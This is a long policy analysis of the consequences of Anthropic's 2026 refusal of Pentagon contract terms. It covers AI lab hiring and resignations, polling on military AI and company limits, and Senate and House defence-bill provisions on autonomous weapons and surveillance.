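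Dropping Maven had done Google little harm, but by April 2026 a refusal risked a designation like Anthropic's. Even an executive who agreed with the protesters on every point might have signed. The greater risk of refusing, together with leaders who now wanted the work, explains the outcome better than layoffs do.

Timing probably hurt Google's employees as well. OpenAI's staff protested while customers were leaving and the Pentagon still needed a replacement for Claude. When Google's employees protested two months later, the public was paying less attention and the Pentagon had other suppliers.

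### Whether refusing attracts staff

Emil Michael suspected Anthropic of using the dispute to recruit OpenAI's researchers, but Anthropic has attracted many of its competitors' staff since long before February 2026. Fortune (2025) reported figures from SignalFire, a venture capital firm, showing that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. The ratio for DeepMind was almost 11 to 1. Anthropic had kept 80 percent of the people it had hired over the previous two years, compared with 78 percent at DeepMind and 67 percent at OpenAI.

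According to more recent figures from the research firm Zeki, reported by Fortune (2026), Anthropic hired 22 researchers and advanced engineers in 2025 for each one who left, and OpenAI hired 5.7. DeepMind's ratio fell from about 12 in the spring of 2023 to about 2 in the summer of 2026. That decline began before the Pentagon deal, so it is weak evidence that the deal drove staff away. Business Report's *How the AI arms race has become a war for talent* adds that DeepMind's share of such hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa fell from 49 percent in 2022–23 to 18.6 percent in 2025–26. Some former employees blame the lab's turn from long-term science to commercial products.

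Where people went after leaving doesn't clearly suggest that they left over conscience either. In the year to August 2026, 25 percent of those leaving DeepMind went to Anthropic, but 35 percent went to Meta or OpenAI, and OpenAI had signed with the Pentagon. In *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, employees told Nolan (2026) that people were leaving because of aggressive poaching, frustration at falling behind, and the hope of getting rich by joining a lab before it went public. They also described burnout, and one had been working 60-hour weeks for a long time.

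John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work at DeepMind, joined Anthropic in June, the same week that Noam Shazeer, a leader of the Gemini project, left for OpenAI. Neither gave a public reason. Kahn thought Jumper saw a better scientific opportunity (*Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet's efforts*, 2026). Researchers were changing jobs throughout the industry, and by August four co-founders had left the start-up Thinking Machines within a year (Axios, *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*, 2026).

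There is too little data to say whether the refusal helped Anthropic hire or keep staff. No published figures compare the months just before February 27 with the months just after, or separate objections to military work from pay, workload or research interests. Anthropic was already so attractive to researchers that any added appeal would be hard to detect. The refusal does not seem to have driven many people away, since a wave of departures from such a closely watched company would probably have been reported.

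### What employees paid

A few people left Google over its military work and said so. In June, a Google director resigned over the Pentagon contracts (Collins, 2026, *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*). Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind researcher, left in October because he thought Google had no right to control, and little ability to see, how the Pentagon used its AI. Liguori, who had been working on more efficient electricity grids, stopped work the day after the deal became public and formally resigned on October 20. She also objected to Google's Israeli contracts (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*).

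Liguori said her contract barred her from criticising Google for the rest of her life, and that colleagues feared retaliation, according to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026). Google replied that it has safe channels for raising concerns and strict rules against retaliation. In early November, a Google executive told British staff that the company would not enforce the clause against former staff who criticise it (Breese, *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, 2026). Liguori thus won a concession for her former colleagues, but it did not affect the contracts.

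Each resignation also removes a critic from the company. One DeepMind employee told the BBC that many motivated people might leave and that Google could replace them with people early in their careers, in "a changing of the guard". In his account of exit and voice, Hirschman argued that the people most willing to protest are often the first to leave. Some London staff organised instead of leaving, and in May they launched the first formal attempt to unionise a frontier AI lab. Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily but offered talks through Britain's conciliation service. Those talks were still at an early stage in August.

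When a company refuses, employees who want to do military work may see their project end and their expertise lose its value. Google's staff faced this after Maven, and so did the people at Anthropic who had built and sold Claude Gov. But Anthropic still sought defence customers. Groz, writing for The American Prospect, found it advertising for someone to lead its national security sales, including to the Department of War, for up to $700,000 a year.

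The export order in June also covered foreign nationals living in the United States, so, read literally, it could have barred Anthropic's foreign engineers from using models they had helped to build. There seems to be no public account of how it affected their work. Anthropic obeyed this order, so any harm to its foreign employees resulted from the February refusal only if officials issued the order partly to punish the company.

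## Public opinion

Both sides in these disputes have claimed public support. In March 2016 the Justice Department was promoting a poll in which half of Americans wanted Apple to unlock Farook's iPhone (Gruber 2016). Ten years later, groups that disliked the Pentagon's terms were publicising polls that favoured Anthropic.

A poll about a refusal can measure whether people agree with the company's red line, whether they think a company should be allowed to set one, or whether they have heard of the dispute. Someone may want a human to approve every air strike but think elected officials should make that rule. People who have never heard of the dispute will often answer anyway, relying on what the pollster has just told them.

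### Support for the red lines

Anthropic's limit on weapons matched what worries people most about military AI. For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries in January 2026, the month before the refusal. Of six military uses of AI, fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular in every country. People were more willing to accept the other five, including AI that helps humans decide on lethal strikes.

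On February 25, the day before Amodei publicly refused, the polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 1,976 American adults for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports that 79 percent wanted a human to make the final decision before any use of lethal force, including 81 percent of Democrats and 81 percent of Republicans. Twenty-one percent wanted the country to develop and deploy AI-controlled weapons, while 49 percent preferred that it research them without deploying them.

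Americans for Responsible Innovation, the advocacy group that had warned about rubber-stamp approvals, also commissioned a Morning Consult poll of 2,200 adults, conducted March 6–8. Seventy-five percent said that decisions about lethal force should involve "meaningful human judgment" instead of being left entirely to AI (Rocco, 2026, *New Poll*). The group had a stake in the result, because its president and head of policy had just signed a letter asking Congress to investigate Anthropic's designation.

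Neither result shows that people sided with Anthropic against the Pentagon. Hegseth could have agreed with the 75 percent, since the Pentagon's own directive on autonomous weapons requires human judgment. The statement accepted by 79 percent is stricter than Anthropic's policy, because Amodei thought that fully autonomous weapons might one day be necessary.

Quinnipiac University, which had no stake in the dispute, interviewed 1,397 adults by telephone on March 19–23. Its poll, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found that 51 percent opposed the military using AI to select targets and 36 percent supported it. Anthropic allowed this use as long as a human made the final decision, so many people apparently wanted a tighter limit than the company did.

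Opinion on surveillance varied more with the wording. In the ITIF poll, 70 percent agreed that using AI to monitor Americans without a warrant violates the Fourth Amendment. But when Quinnipiac asked about the military using AI in surveillance "for security purposes", without mentioning Americans or warrants, respondents split 45 to 44 in favour. Neither poll covered Amodei's objection, which concerned data the government buys lawfully.

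### Whether a company may set the limit

In the ITIF poll, 67 percent said technology companies have a responsibility to limit how people use their products, even if the government disagrees. Support fell to 53 percent when the question offered the alternative of making companies give the military full access, which 29 percent chose.

Several pollsters asked similar questions after Trump and Hegseth acted against Anthropic. YouGov (2026), polling for The Economist, asked whether AI companies should be able to restrict military use of their tools. Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) described the dispute and asked voters whether they sided with Anthropic or Hegseth. Demand Progress' *Voters Strongly Oppose Trump Admin's Plans to Use AI for Spying, War* (2026) reports a Data for Progress poll on whether the government should be able to compel AI companies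 to give it "unrestricted access".

| Poll, 2026 | Sample | Company's side | Government's side | Democrats (company–government) | Republicans (company–government) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning Consult for ITIF, February 25 | 1,976 adults | 53% | 29% | 58% for the company | 43% for the company |
| Data for Progress for Demand Progress, March 6–8: military operations | 1,251 likely voters | 53% | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
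| The same poll: Americans' personal data | 1,251 likely voters | 66% | Not reported | Not reported | 52% for the company |
| YouGov for The Economist, March 6–9 | 1,563 adult citizens | 44% | 25% | 64–10 | 24–47 |
| Change Research, March 8–12 | 1,541 registered voters | 47% | 31% | 78–4 | 14–62 |

The company's side led wherever the pollster reported both sides, but some of the wording favored it. The Pentagon had demanded any *lawful* use of Claude, whereas YouGov's summary describes the alternative as letting the military use AI "any way it wants". The phrase "unrestricted access" also leaves out the limit to lawful use. Demand Progress campaigns against government surveillance and published its poll while pressing Congress to limit a warrantless surveillance law. Its headline says that voters "strongly oppose" the administration's plans, which overstates a result of 53 percent.

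ITIF's vice president, Daniel Castro, argued that Congress should write the limits on military AI into law instead of leaving them to standoffs between the Pentagon and individual firms. ITIF also reported in its press release that half of Americans considered penalising Anthropic to be government overreach, while 35 percent called it necessary for national security. Those figures cover only people who knew of the dispute. Among all adults the split was 47 to 29, so the press release understated the margin in Anthropic's favour by three percentage points.

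None of these questions offered Amodei's compromise, in which the Pentagon would drop Anthropic without punishing it. Many respondents on both sides might have preferred that option. Change Research came closest with a separate question about what should happen when a company objects to a military use of its technology. In response, 42 percent said the company should decide, 23 percent wanted the two sides to compromise, and 17 percent said the military should be able to use the technology anyway.

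The polls also suggest the dispute became more partisan within two weeks. On February 25, 43 percent of Republicans thought AI companies should be allowed to restrict their technology. Trump ordered agencies to drop Anthropic two days later, and in YouGov's March poll only 24 percent of Republicans sided with the company. Democratic support rose from 58 to 64 percent. The questions in the two polls differed, but a less favourable wording would probably have lowered support in both parties, so Republicans may have been following the president.

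Change Research claims that support for Anthropic "holds across party lines", but Republicans in its poll backed Hegseth by 62 to 14. Naming Hegseth in the question probably widened the gap by prompting people to judge him as well as the contract. Some of his supporters also argued, sensibly, that a company that takes the government's money should not dictate how the government uses what it bought. One compared Anthropic to a fork maker that tells customers they may not use its forks right-handed.

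Public support for Anthropic came with little trust in AI companies. In the ITIF poll, 14 percent of respondents said they trusted AI companies most on decisions about AI, and another 14 percent chose the military. An independent scientific or ethics board came first with 22 percent, and 25 percent were not sure. In YouGov's poll, people who expected AI to harm society backed the companies' right to restrict it by 52 to 18, while those who expected it to do good were almost evenly divided. Many of Anthropic's supporters in these polls may simply have wanted less military AI.

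### Polls that favoured the Pentagon or split evenly

A marketing agency that advises defence technology firms got a very different answer. *Anthropic and US Government Split Is a Marketing Lesson* (Robbins, 2026) reports that 48 percent of the 1,000 Americans the agency surveyed in March approved of labelling Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and 24 percent disapproved. Robbins does not give the full question. Few people know what the label means in law, and it sounds like a routine safety measure. In the same survey, 61 percent wanted private AI companies to have at least a limited say over military uses, and 56 percent worried at least somewhat that the case would discourage companies from speaking up about dangerous uses.

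In a survey that the market research firm EMI Research Solutions (2026) published that spring, 31 percent of respondents supported AI firms working with the government on national security or defence technology, 32 percent opposed it, and 37 percent did neither. Republicans were in favour by 47 to 19, while Democrats were against by 39 to 25. The question was about military work in general, so someone who opposed such work might have admired Anthropic for refusing the Pentagon's terms or disliked it for selling Claude to the Pentagon at all.

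EMI drew its respondents from several online panels (pools of people who have agreed to take surveys). Support was 42 percent in one panel and 22 percent in another. Some of the gap may be chance, and EMI has a reason to publicise it because it sells samples that blend panels. Still, a 20-point gap suggests that the other online polls could be off by more than their stated margins of error of two to four points.

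### How the question changes the answer

The best evidence on framing comes from a Gallup survey of 3,128 adults, conducted from April 25 to May 5, 2025, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them*. Gallup's partner was the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with America's technological competition with China. Vigers and Lall report in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* that people opposed developing autonomous AI weapons by 48 to 39 percent, but supported it by 53 to 32 percent when asked to suppose that other countries had developed such weapons first.

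Hegseth's January memorandum had appealed to the same kind of race. The questions about Anthropic's right to refuse do not appear to have mentioned foreign rivals, and Anthropic's lead might have been smaller if they had. But people could support building these weapons in response to China and still agree with Amodei that today's models are too unreliable to control them.

Concrete examples also change people's answers. Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026) recorded spoken answers from 1,087 adults between March 23 and April 3. One question described Anthropic's refusal and blacklisting and asked for views on AI in war. Most answers were hostile to military AI, and people from both parties praised Anthropic. In the next question, respondents were told that AI had helped the military identify over 2,000 targets in Iran, and a plurality was supportive. Some who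 objected mentioned the bombing of a girls' school, which the question had left out.

### Apple and the FBI in 2016

Polls had also conflicted ten years earlier, over whether Apple should unlock Farook's phone. Pew Research Center's *More Support for Justice Department Than for Apple* found that the public wanted Apple to unlock it by 51 to 38 percent. An online Reuters/Ipsos poll taken at almost the same time found that more people sided with Apple, by 46 to 35 percent, as Lincoln Daily News reported.

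Other polls taken around the same time had mixed results. Rasmussen Reports' *Is Apple Right To Challenge The FBI?* (2016) found voters against Apple in the first two days of the dispute, and Fox News' *Americans are siding with the FBI in iPhone battle with Apple* (2016) covered a Morning Consult poll with a similar result. Chew (2016), in *A New Poll Shows the Apple-Government Fight Has Split America*, reported a small lead for Apple in an NBC News/Wall Street Journal poll. CBS News' *Apple isn't backing down on iPhone privacy battle* reported a small lead for the FBI later in March.

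| Poll | Dates in 2016 | Sample | FBI's side | Apple's side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rasmussen Reports | February 17–18 | 1,000 likely voters | 50% | 36% |
| Pew Research Center | February 18–21 | 1,002 adults | 51% | 38% |
| Reuters/Ipsos | February 19–23 | More than 1,500 adults | 35% | 46% |
| Morning Consult | February 24–25 | 1,935 registered voters | 51% | Not reported |
| NBC News/Wall Street Journal | March 3–6 | 1,200 registered voters | 42% | 47% |
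| CBS News/New York Times | Mid-March | More than 1,000 people | 50% | 45% |

Most of the differences between the polls match differences in their wording. Reuters/Ipsos told people that Apple feared having to help in future cases and giving hackers a way in, but gave them no argument for the FBI. Pew briefly summarised both sides, but described the phone as coming from "terrorist attacks" and explained little of Apple's worry. iMediaEthics' *Dueling Polls by Pew and Reuters/Ipsos* concluded that neither poll could be trusted. That seems too harsh on Pew, which at least gave both sides' arguments.

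Pew also asked whether Apple should "unlock" the phone, although the court had only told Apple to let the FBI guess the passcode. Pew's Alec Tyson told NPR's *Poll* (2016) that this was the clearest way to ask. Some of Rasmussen Reports' wording favored the FBI and some favored Apple. It called Farook "one of the terrorists who committed the massacre", but described a judge's order as merely an FBI request.

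The NBC/Wall Street Journal question was probably the fairest. *Americans Divided on Whether Apple Should Help FBI*, NBC News Clone's copy of the network's story, says the question set national security and the government's need for information against the risk of later demands and of theft by hackers. In both polls where Apple led, the question mentioned later cases and hackers. Yet more than eight in ten people in the CBS/New York Times poll thought helping the FBI would probably set a precedent, and half still wanted Apple to do it, so some evidently supported helping even though they expected a precedent.

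Republicans and Democrats disagreed less about Apple than they did about Anthropic in 2026. Pew found that 56 percent of Republicans and 55 percent of Democrats sided with the FBI. Support for Apple differed by 17 points between the parties in the Reuters/Ipsos poll, while support for Anthropic differed by 64 points in the Change Research poll.

### Attention, persistence and votes

Far more people had heard a lot about Apple's dispute than about Anthropic's. Within a week of the court order to Apple, 39 percent of Pew's respondents had heard a lot about it and another 36 percent a little. In a Morning Consult poll for ITIF, only 12 percent had heard a lot about the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, and 56 percent had heard little or nothing. Awareness must have risen after Trump's order two days later, but in Slingshot's survey a month later, most people still knew too little about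 the AI companies to tell them apart.

Polls from later in 2026 show lasting unease about AI. In late July, YouGov found that 63 percent of Americans, including 56 percent of Republicans, thought AI was advancing too quickly. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reported a figure of 64 percent from an October poll. Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026) found in June that trust in AI remained low and had barely changed in a year. These results suggest that the public would still favour limits, but they don't show whether it still favoured Anthropic, because the polls asked about AI in general.

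The dispute probably decided few votes in the November midterm elections. When YouGov asked people in March to choose their most important issue from a list of 15 that did not include AI, 23 percent chose inflation, 6 percent national security and 5 percent civil liberties. By early October, the share choosing inflation had reached a new high, according to YouGov.

AI mattered in the campaign, but often as a local issue. In September, PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) reported growing concern about its effect on the environment. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) found majorities for both views in its title. Data centres are visible to voters and can affect their electricity bills, unlike the clauses of a classified contract.

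### Whether popularity decided the outcome

At least half the respondents sided with the FBI in four of the six polls, and support for Apple never reached 50 percent. The government dropped its demand anyway because an outside vendor had opened the phone, and the Burr–Feinstein bill failed in Congress. Divided public opinion may have helped Apple a little, since politicians who opposed the bill were not defying an angry majority.

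Anthropic was more popular but got less from the government. The Pentagon replaced Claude and kept its "any lawful use" clause. Judge Lin ruled for the company on legal grounds that did not depend on public opinion.

The small number of customers who acted may have had more influence than the many people who agreed with them. After some customers boycotted ChatGPT and Claude topped the App Store, OpenAI negotiated its surveillance amendment by March 2, four days before YouGov began polling the public. Altman could lose those customers immediately, while Republicans in Congress had less to fear because their own voters backed Hegseth by more than four to one.

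## Laws and rules that followed

Republican senators were more open to limits on military AI than their voters' support for Hegseth would suggest. In June 2026 the Republican-controlled Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill with rules on autonomous weapons and domestic monitoring, the subjects of Anthropic's two red lines. As of early December these rules are not law, and they are weaker than Anthropic wanted.

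Any senator can put an issue on the agenda by drafting a bill, even one that nobody expects to pass. Getting text into a bill with a real chance of passing is harder, because the sponsors have to win over colleagues who disagree. Officials don't have to change anything until the bill becomes law. A lab's refusal that only puts an issue on the agenda has therefore drawn attention to it but has not yet influenced policy.

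The most promising bill for military AI is the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which sets Pentagon policy and has passed Congress every year for more than six decades. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) calls it one of the few "must-pass" bills. The paper also notes that negotiators dropped a ban on state AI laws from last year's version shortly before it passed, so a provision can fail very late.

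### How the red lines reached the Senate

Senators began drafting legislation within weeks of the refusal. Axios' *Dems drafting AI guardrails for autonomous weapons, domestic spying* reported in March that Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, was writing limits on the use of AI for autonomous weapons and domestic spying, and hoped to attach them to the defence bill. Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican, called the administration's treatment of Anthropic "sophomoric".

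By mid-June several Democrats had introduced bills. Kirsten Gillibrand wanted to stop the military from using AI to target nuclear weapons. A bill by Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam would make commanders keep "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force. Schiff and Elissa Slotkin each had a proposal. The most influential bill came from Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defence spending subcommittee, and Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee.

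In *Ranking Members Coons, Reed introduce bill to require human safeguards* (2026), Senator Chris Coons's office linked the two senators' bill to the dispute, explaining that it followed the Pentagon's attempts to blacklist AI companies for insisting on safeguards. Coons accused officials of threatening companies that "balk at demands to perform illegal acts". That misdescribes the dispute, because the Pentagon had asked for *lawful* uses and Amodei's complaint about surveillance was that much of it is legal. If Coons thinks the law already forbids these uses, he has less reason to write a new ban on them.

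Congress would probably have legislated on autonomous weapons this year without Anthropic. It had added a requirement about Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, to each of the three previous defence acts, as Basumallik and colleagues describe:

- The act for fiscal 2024 requires the Pentagon to brief Congress within 30 days of changing the directive.
- The act for fiscal 2025 requires yearly reports, through 2029, on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys.
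- The act for fiscal 2026 requires it to tell Congress within 30 days when it waives the directive's review process.

These were all reporting duties, whereas the Senate's new text would set standards. The refusal may have encouraged this change, but senators had other reasons for it. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) attributes their interest to growing unease about the administration's changes to Pentagon AI policy, including Hegseth's "any lawful use" instruction, which came before the refusal. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) interprets both chambers' bills as attempts to restrain the Pentagon after disputes over the Iran war and the firing of senior officers.

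The case that Anthropic put surveillance on the defence agenda is stronger. None of the major AI provisions in the previous year's act dealt with surveillance. Concern about the government buying personal data was older, though. In April 2024 the House passed a bill to stop police and intelligence agencies from buying personal records they would otherwise need a warrant to get, but the Senate never voted on it. Amodei's refusal connected that concern to military AI and gave senators a current example.

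### What the Senate committee approved

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its bill on June 10, two days after Coons and Reed introduced theirs. According to Liang, the Republican majority accepted text that largely follows the Coons–Reed bill and borrows heavily from Kelly's. The committee says the text would write the Pentagon's existing review process into law, with standards for human judgment and testing, a list of prohibited uses, and a central record of incidents.

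The committee would require autonomous weapons to let a human operator supervise them, intervene and shut them down, and to record how they select targets. The Pentagon's testing office would check that the weapons work in realistic conditions, although the administration had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

Republicans had their own reasons to accept this, since the text directs the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of AI and autonomy, and other parts of the bill would speed up the military's adoption of AI agents. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) attributes the proposal to the dispute in its headline, but "ban" overstates what the bill would do about either autonomous weapons or surveillance.

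On weapons, the bill would prohibit lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase from Directive 3000.09, which has never clearly defined it. Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, quoted by Basumallik and colleagues, says the directive allows a person to decide to launch a weapon that then operates on its own. The committee's requirements for supervision and shutdown are stricter, but the bill still would not require a person to approve each target.

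The Coons–Reed bill, formally the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), would also let the defense secretary waive the review requirements for a weapon that no human continuously monitors, if he finds it safer and more reliable than the supervised alternatives. He would have to notify the congressional defense committees, any of which could object within 30 days.

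This is fairly close to Amodei's position, since he objected to fully autonomous weapons only while they were unreliable. Axios' *Dems introduce bill for "responsible" defense AI* (2026) quotes a memo saying human oversight and a manual override would be necessary "until AI systems achieve a reliability threshold". But the bill would let Hegseth decide when a weapon is reliable enough, whereas Anthropic wanted to make that decision for its own model. The committees' power to object may also be unenforceable, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress cannot overrule an executive decision without passing a law.

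The Coons–Reed bill would stop the Pentagon from using AI to monitor, track or profile people in the United States without a warrant, "regardless of the origin of the data used", which seems to cover data the government has bought. But it exempts "activities conducted in accordance with applicable provisions of law". Buying personal records is generally legal, so the exemption could allow what Amodei objected to. Liang notes that the committee's protections against domestic surveillance are less specific than those in the other Democratic senators' bills.

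| Subject | What Anthropic wanted | Coons–Reed bill, which the Senate committee largely followed | House version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully autonomous weapons | No use of Claude while AI is too unreliable | "Appropriate levels of human judgment", with an exception for weapons that the secretary finds safer | Pentagon must update its own policy within a year and preserve human command responsibility |
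| Surveillance of people in the US | No mass surveillance, even with data the government can legally buy | No monitoring without a warrant, except where the law already allows it | No comparable ban reported |
| AI decisions to launch nuclear weapons | Not one of its red lines | Prohibited | No comparable ban reported |
| Punishing a supplier for its limits | No designation or threats | Not covered | No protection reported |

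Anthropic had little influence on the nuclear clause. Members of both parties had proposed a similar ban in 2023, and the committee left out Gillibrand's stricter rule on targeting.

Even in this weak form, the Senate text would address one of Anthropic's complaints about the "any lawful use" clause. It would make the standard of human judgment a legal limit on the Pentagon that a defense secretary could not rewrite. The limit would apply to Gemini and ChatGPT as well as Claude, whereas a contract with one company covers only that company's models.

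It would also satisfy the Pentagon's best argument, that elected officials, not suppliers, should set the rules. Hegseth could still reasonably object that statutes change slowly while the technology changes fast. To address that risk, Basumallik and colleagues suggest that a detailed law could expire after a year or two, so that Congress would have to review it. They also point out that the Senate text does not directly address the directive's existing waiver for urgent military needs. Officials might keep using that waiver.

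### Bills that went further than Anthropic

Schiff's U.S. Senate bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), matches Amodei's worry about surveillance much more closely. It would bar the Pentagon from using AI to work out where anyone in the United States is, has been or will be, including with data from commercial brokers, unless a court order authorised it or the law required it. It would also make a named commander accountable for each use of force and bar drones that lose contact with their operators from choosing new targets.

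But the bill has a serious drafting problem. It exempts "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems" from several sections, including the one with the surveillance bans. The Pentagon could argue that a program for analysing people's phone records is not a weapon, so the bans do not apply to it. Directive 3000.09 contains a similar exemption, which makes sense there because the directive covers only weapons. The Coons–Reed bill has the same exemption but does not apply it to its list of prohibited uses.

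On July 17, House Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Tom Barrett introduced the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reports that for the first five years, commanders would have to use a non-AI source to verify any target an AI system proposed. Missile defence would be exempt. Barrett said that AI "should never be the one making life-or-death decisions", according to Representative Sara Jacobs's office (2026).

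The verification rule would have applied to the targets Maven proposed in Iran, a use that Anthropic's red lines allowed. It also addresses the worry that a hurried operator will approve whatever the software suggests. The bill's general requirement is looser, since "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" would satisfy it, and oversight alone could mean watching a screen.

These stricter proposals have had less effect than the Coons–Reed text, because the Senate committee put that text into a bill that Congress is likely to pass in some form.

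### Where the defence bill stands

The House passed its version on July 22 by 216 to 212. It would require the Pentagon to update its policy on autonomous weapons within a year of the bill becoming law, and to include procedures for identifying the people responsible for authorising, supervising and ending each use of force. It leaves most other details to the Pentagon.

Many of the legislators most sympathetic to Anthropic's limits have been voting against the bills that could make them law. *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026) reports that House Democrats overwhelmingly opposed the bill because of the Iran war, and that Senate Democrats had blocked their chamber's version a week earlier for the same reason. The Senate voted 50 to 46 to start debate, ten short of the 60 votes needed (LegiScan, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). The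 surveillance and weapons clauses did not affect the result.

President Trump's campaign for a voter-identification law, the SAVE America Act, has added another obstacle. He said he would sign no other legislation until the act reached him, and House Republicans arranged to attach it to the defence bill before sending the bill to the Senate. Senate Republican leaders have said they do not have the votes to pass the act.

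The defence bill had made no visible progress by October 15, when *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House's text with the Senate committee's. The two chambers do not appear to have agreed on a final version since. If they do not finish before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, the bills will lapse and the next Congress will have to start again.

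Congress will probably pass a defence act eventually, and negotiators could use either chamber's language on AI. If they use the Senate's, Anthropic could claim some influence over a weapons rule weaker than its own, and perhaps over a surveillance clause with a large gap. If they use the House's, Anthropic's refusal will have produced little more than an instruction to update a directive that Trump has already told Hegseth to rewrite.

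### The Pentagon's own rules

The executive branch has moved faster than Congress, mostly away from Anthropic's position. Anthropic's refusal did not lead Hegseth to withdraw his "any lawful use" instruction, though it probably helped OpenAI obtain its narrower surveillance terms.

NSPM-11, Trump's memorandum of June 5, required Hegseth to update Directive 3000.09 by September 3 and to review it every year. The stated aims include accounting for AI's "rapidly evolving capabilities" and ensuring that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities", according to Basumallik and colleagues. As of early December, the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new directive, so the January 2023 version is presumably still in force.

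There was a good case for updating the existing directive, which predates the military's use of frontier models in its operations. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, also points out that people still disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means. Trump's stated aims would allow a new version either to state more clearly when a human has to be involved or to make the existing requirements easier to meet.

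Officials might well have rewritten the directive even if Anthropic had signed. Hegseth had already told his department in January to put speed ahead of some safety concerns. The reference to the chain of command does sound like a response to Anthropic, because officials had accused the company of wanting a say in military operations. The order to end some companies' contracts, which worked against Anthropic, is a stronger sign that the refusal affected NSPM-11.

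Hegseth has also been preparing to use many more autonomous systems. On September 30 he announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, a headquarters for the military's drones and robots. A November 30 memo obtained by Vincent (2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*) sets October 1, 2027, as the date for the command to begin operating. Officials are to discuss its powers with Congress by the end of December. According to the memo, if Congress does not legislate, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

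Senators from both parties had wanted a similar command. The committee's bill would permit one for robotic and autonomous systems and would also set rules on human judgment. If negotiators drop those rules and Hegseth goes ahead, the military will have the command without the limits senators proposed. The command would not necessarily cross Anthropic's red line, because drones need not choose their own targets, but it would give the Pentagon more opportunities to use weapons that choose theirs.

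### Anthropic's access after the refusal

Anthropic lost most of its access to the Pentagon in February. It kept or rebuilt access elsewhere in the government through talks with the White House about Mythos and with the Commerce Department about future models.

The administration's divisions became public in September. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Axios, "We trust Anthropic," and added, "They've done what we asked. They're back on the right side." *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) reports that Michael posted the next day that the company was still a supply-chain risk. He was right about its legal status, because Judge Lin had set aside only one of the two designations.

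Lutnick's explanation suggests that Anthropic regained his trust by obeying the June export order and agreeing to the security work he wanted. The refusal did not prevent this, but it probably did not help. Officials also wanted to use Mythos, which gave them a reason to deal with Anthropic whatever they thought of its politics.

Personal relations may have mattered too. Curi writes that personality differences under Amodei's leadership had made the conflict worse, and that the company had been giving his co-founder Tom Brown a larger role in its dealings with the White House. If that change improved relations, Anthropic had lost some of its access because of how it argued rather than because it refused.

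So far this access has produced little influence that outsiders can identify. It did not end the Pentagon's designation or change the "any lawful use" rule. Any influence is most likely to be found in the protocols for future models, but nobody outside the talks can tell which parts Anthropic proposed and which the government would have required anyway.

### Safety laws and election money that came first

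Anthropic's clearest successes on AI safety law came before it refused the Pentagon's demands. In September 2025 it endorsed California's SB 53, which requires the largest AI developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill three weeks later, and New York enacted a similar law that December. Anthropic's support may have helped in California by weakening the claim that AI companies could not work under such rules. But legislators had begun both bills without the company.

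Anthropic had also campaigned against a federal ban on state AI laws, which the Senate removed from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025. State officials, child-safety groups and many Republicans opposed the ban too, and given the margin, the Senate would surely have removed it without Anthropic's help.

Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a proposal from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan that would override state AI laws for three years. Depending on its final wording, it could suspend some of the state requirements that Anthropic supported. A safety group complained that the proposal did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Supporters of a national standard have a fair point that companies should not have to follow fifty different sets of rules.

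Election spending is just as hard to connect to the refusal. On February 12, 2026, two weeks before Amodei turned down the Pentagon's terms, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates in both parties who favour AI safeguards. The donation was partly a response to Leading the Future, a political committee with more than $100 million from technology investors and executives who wanted lighter regulation. Because Anthropic committed the money before the dispute became public, wins or losses by the group's candidates in November are weak evidence of how the refusal affected the company's influence.

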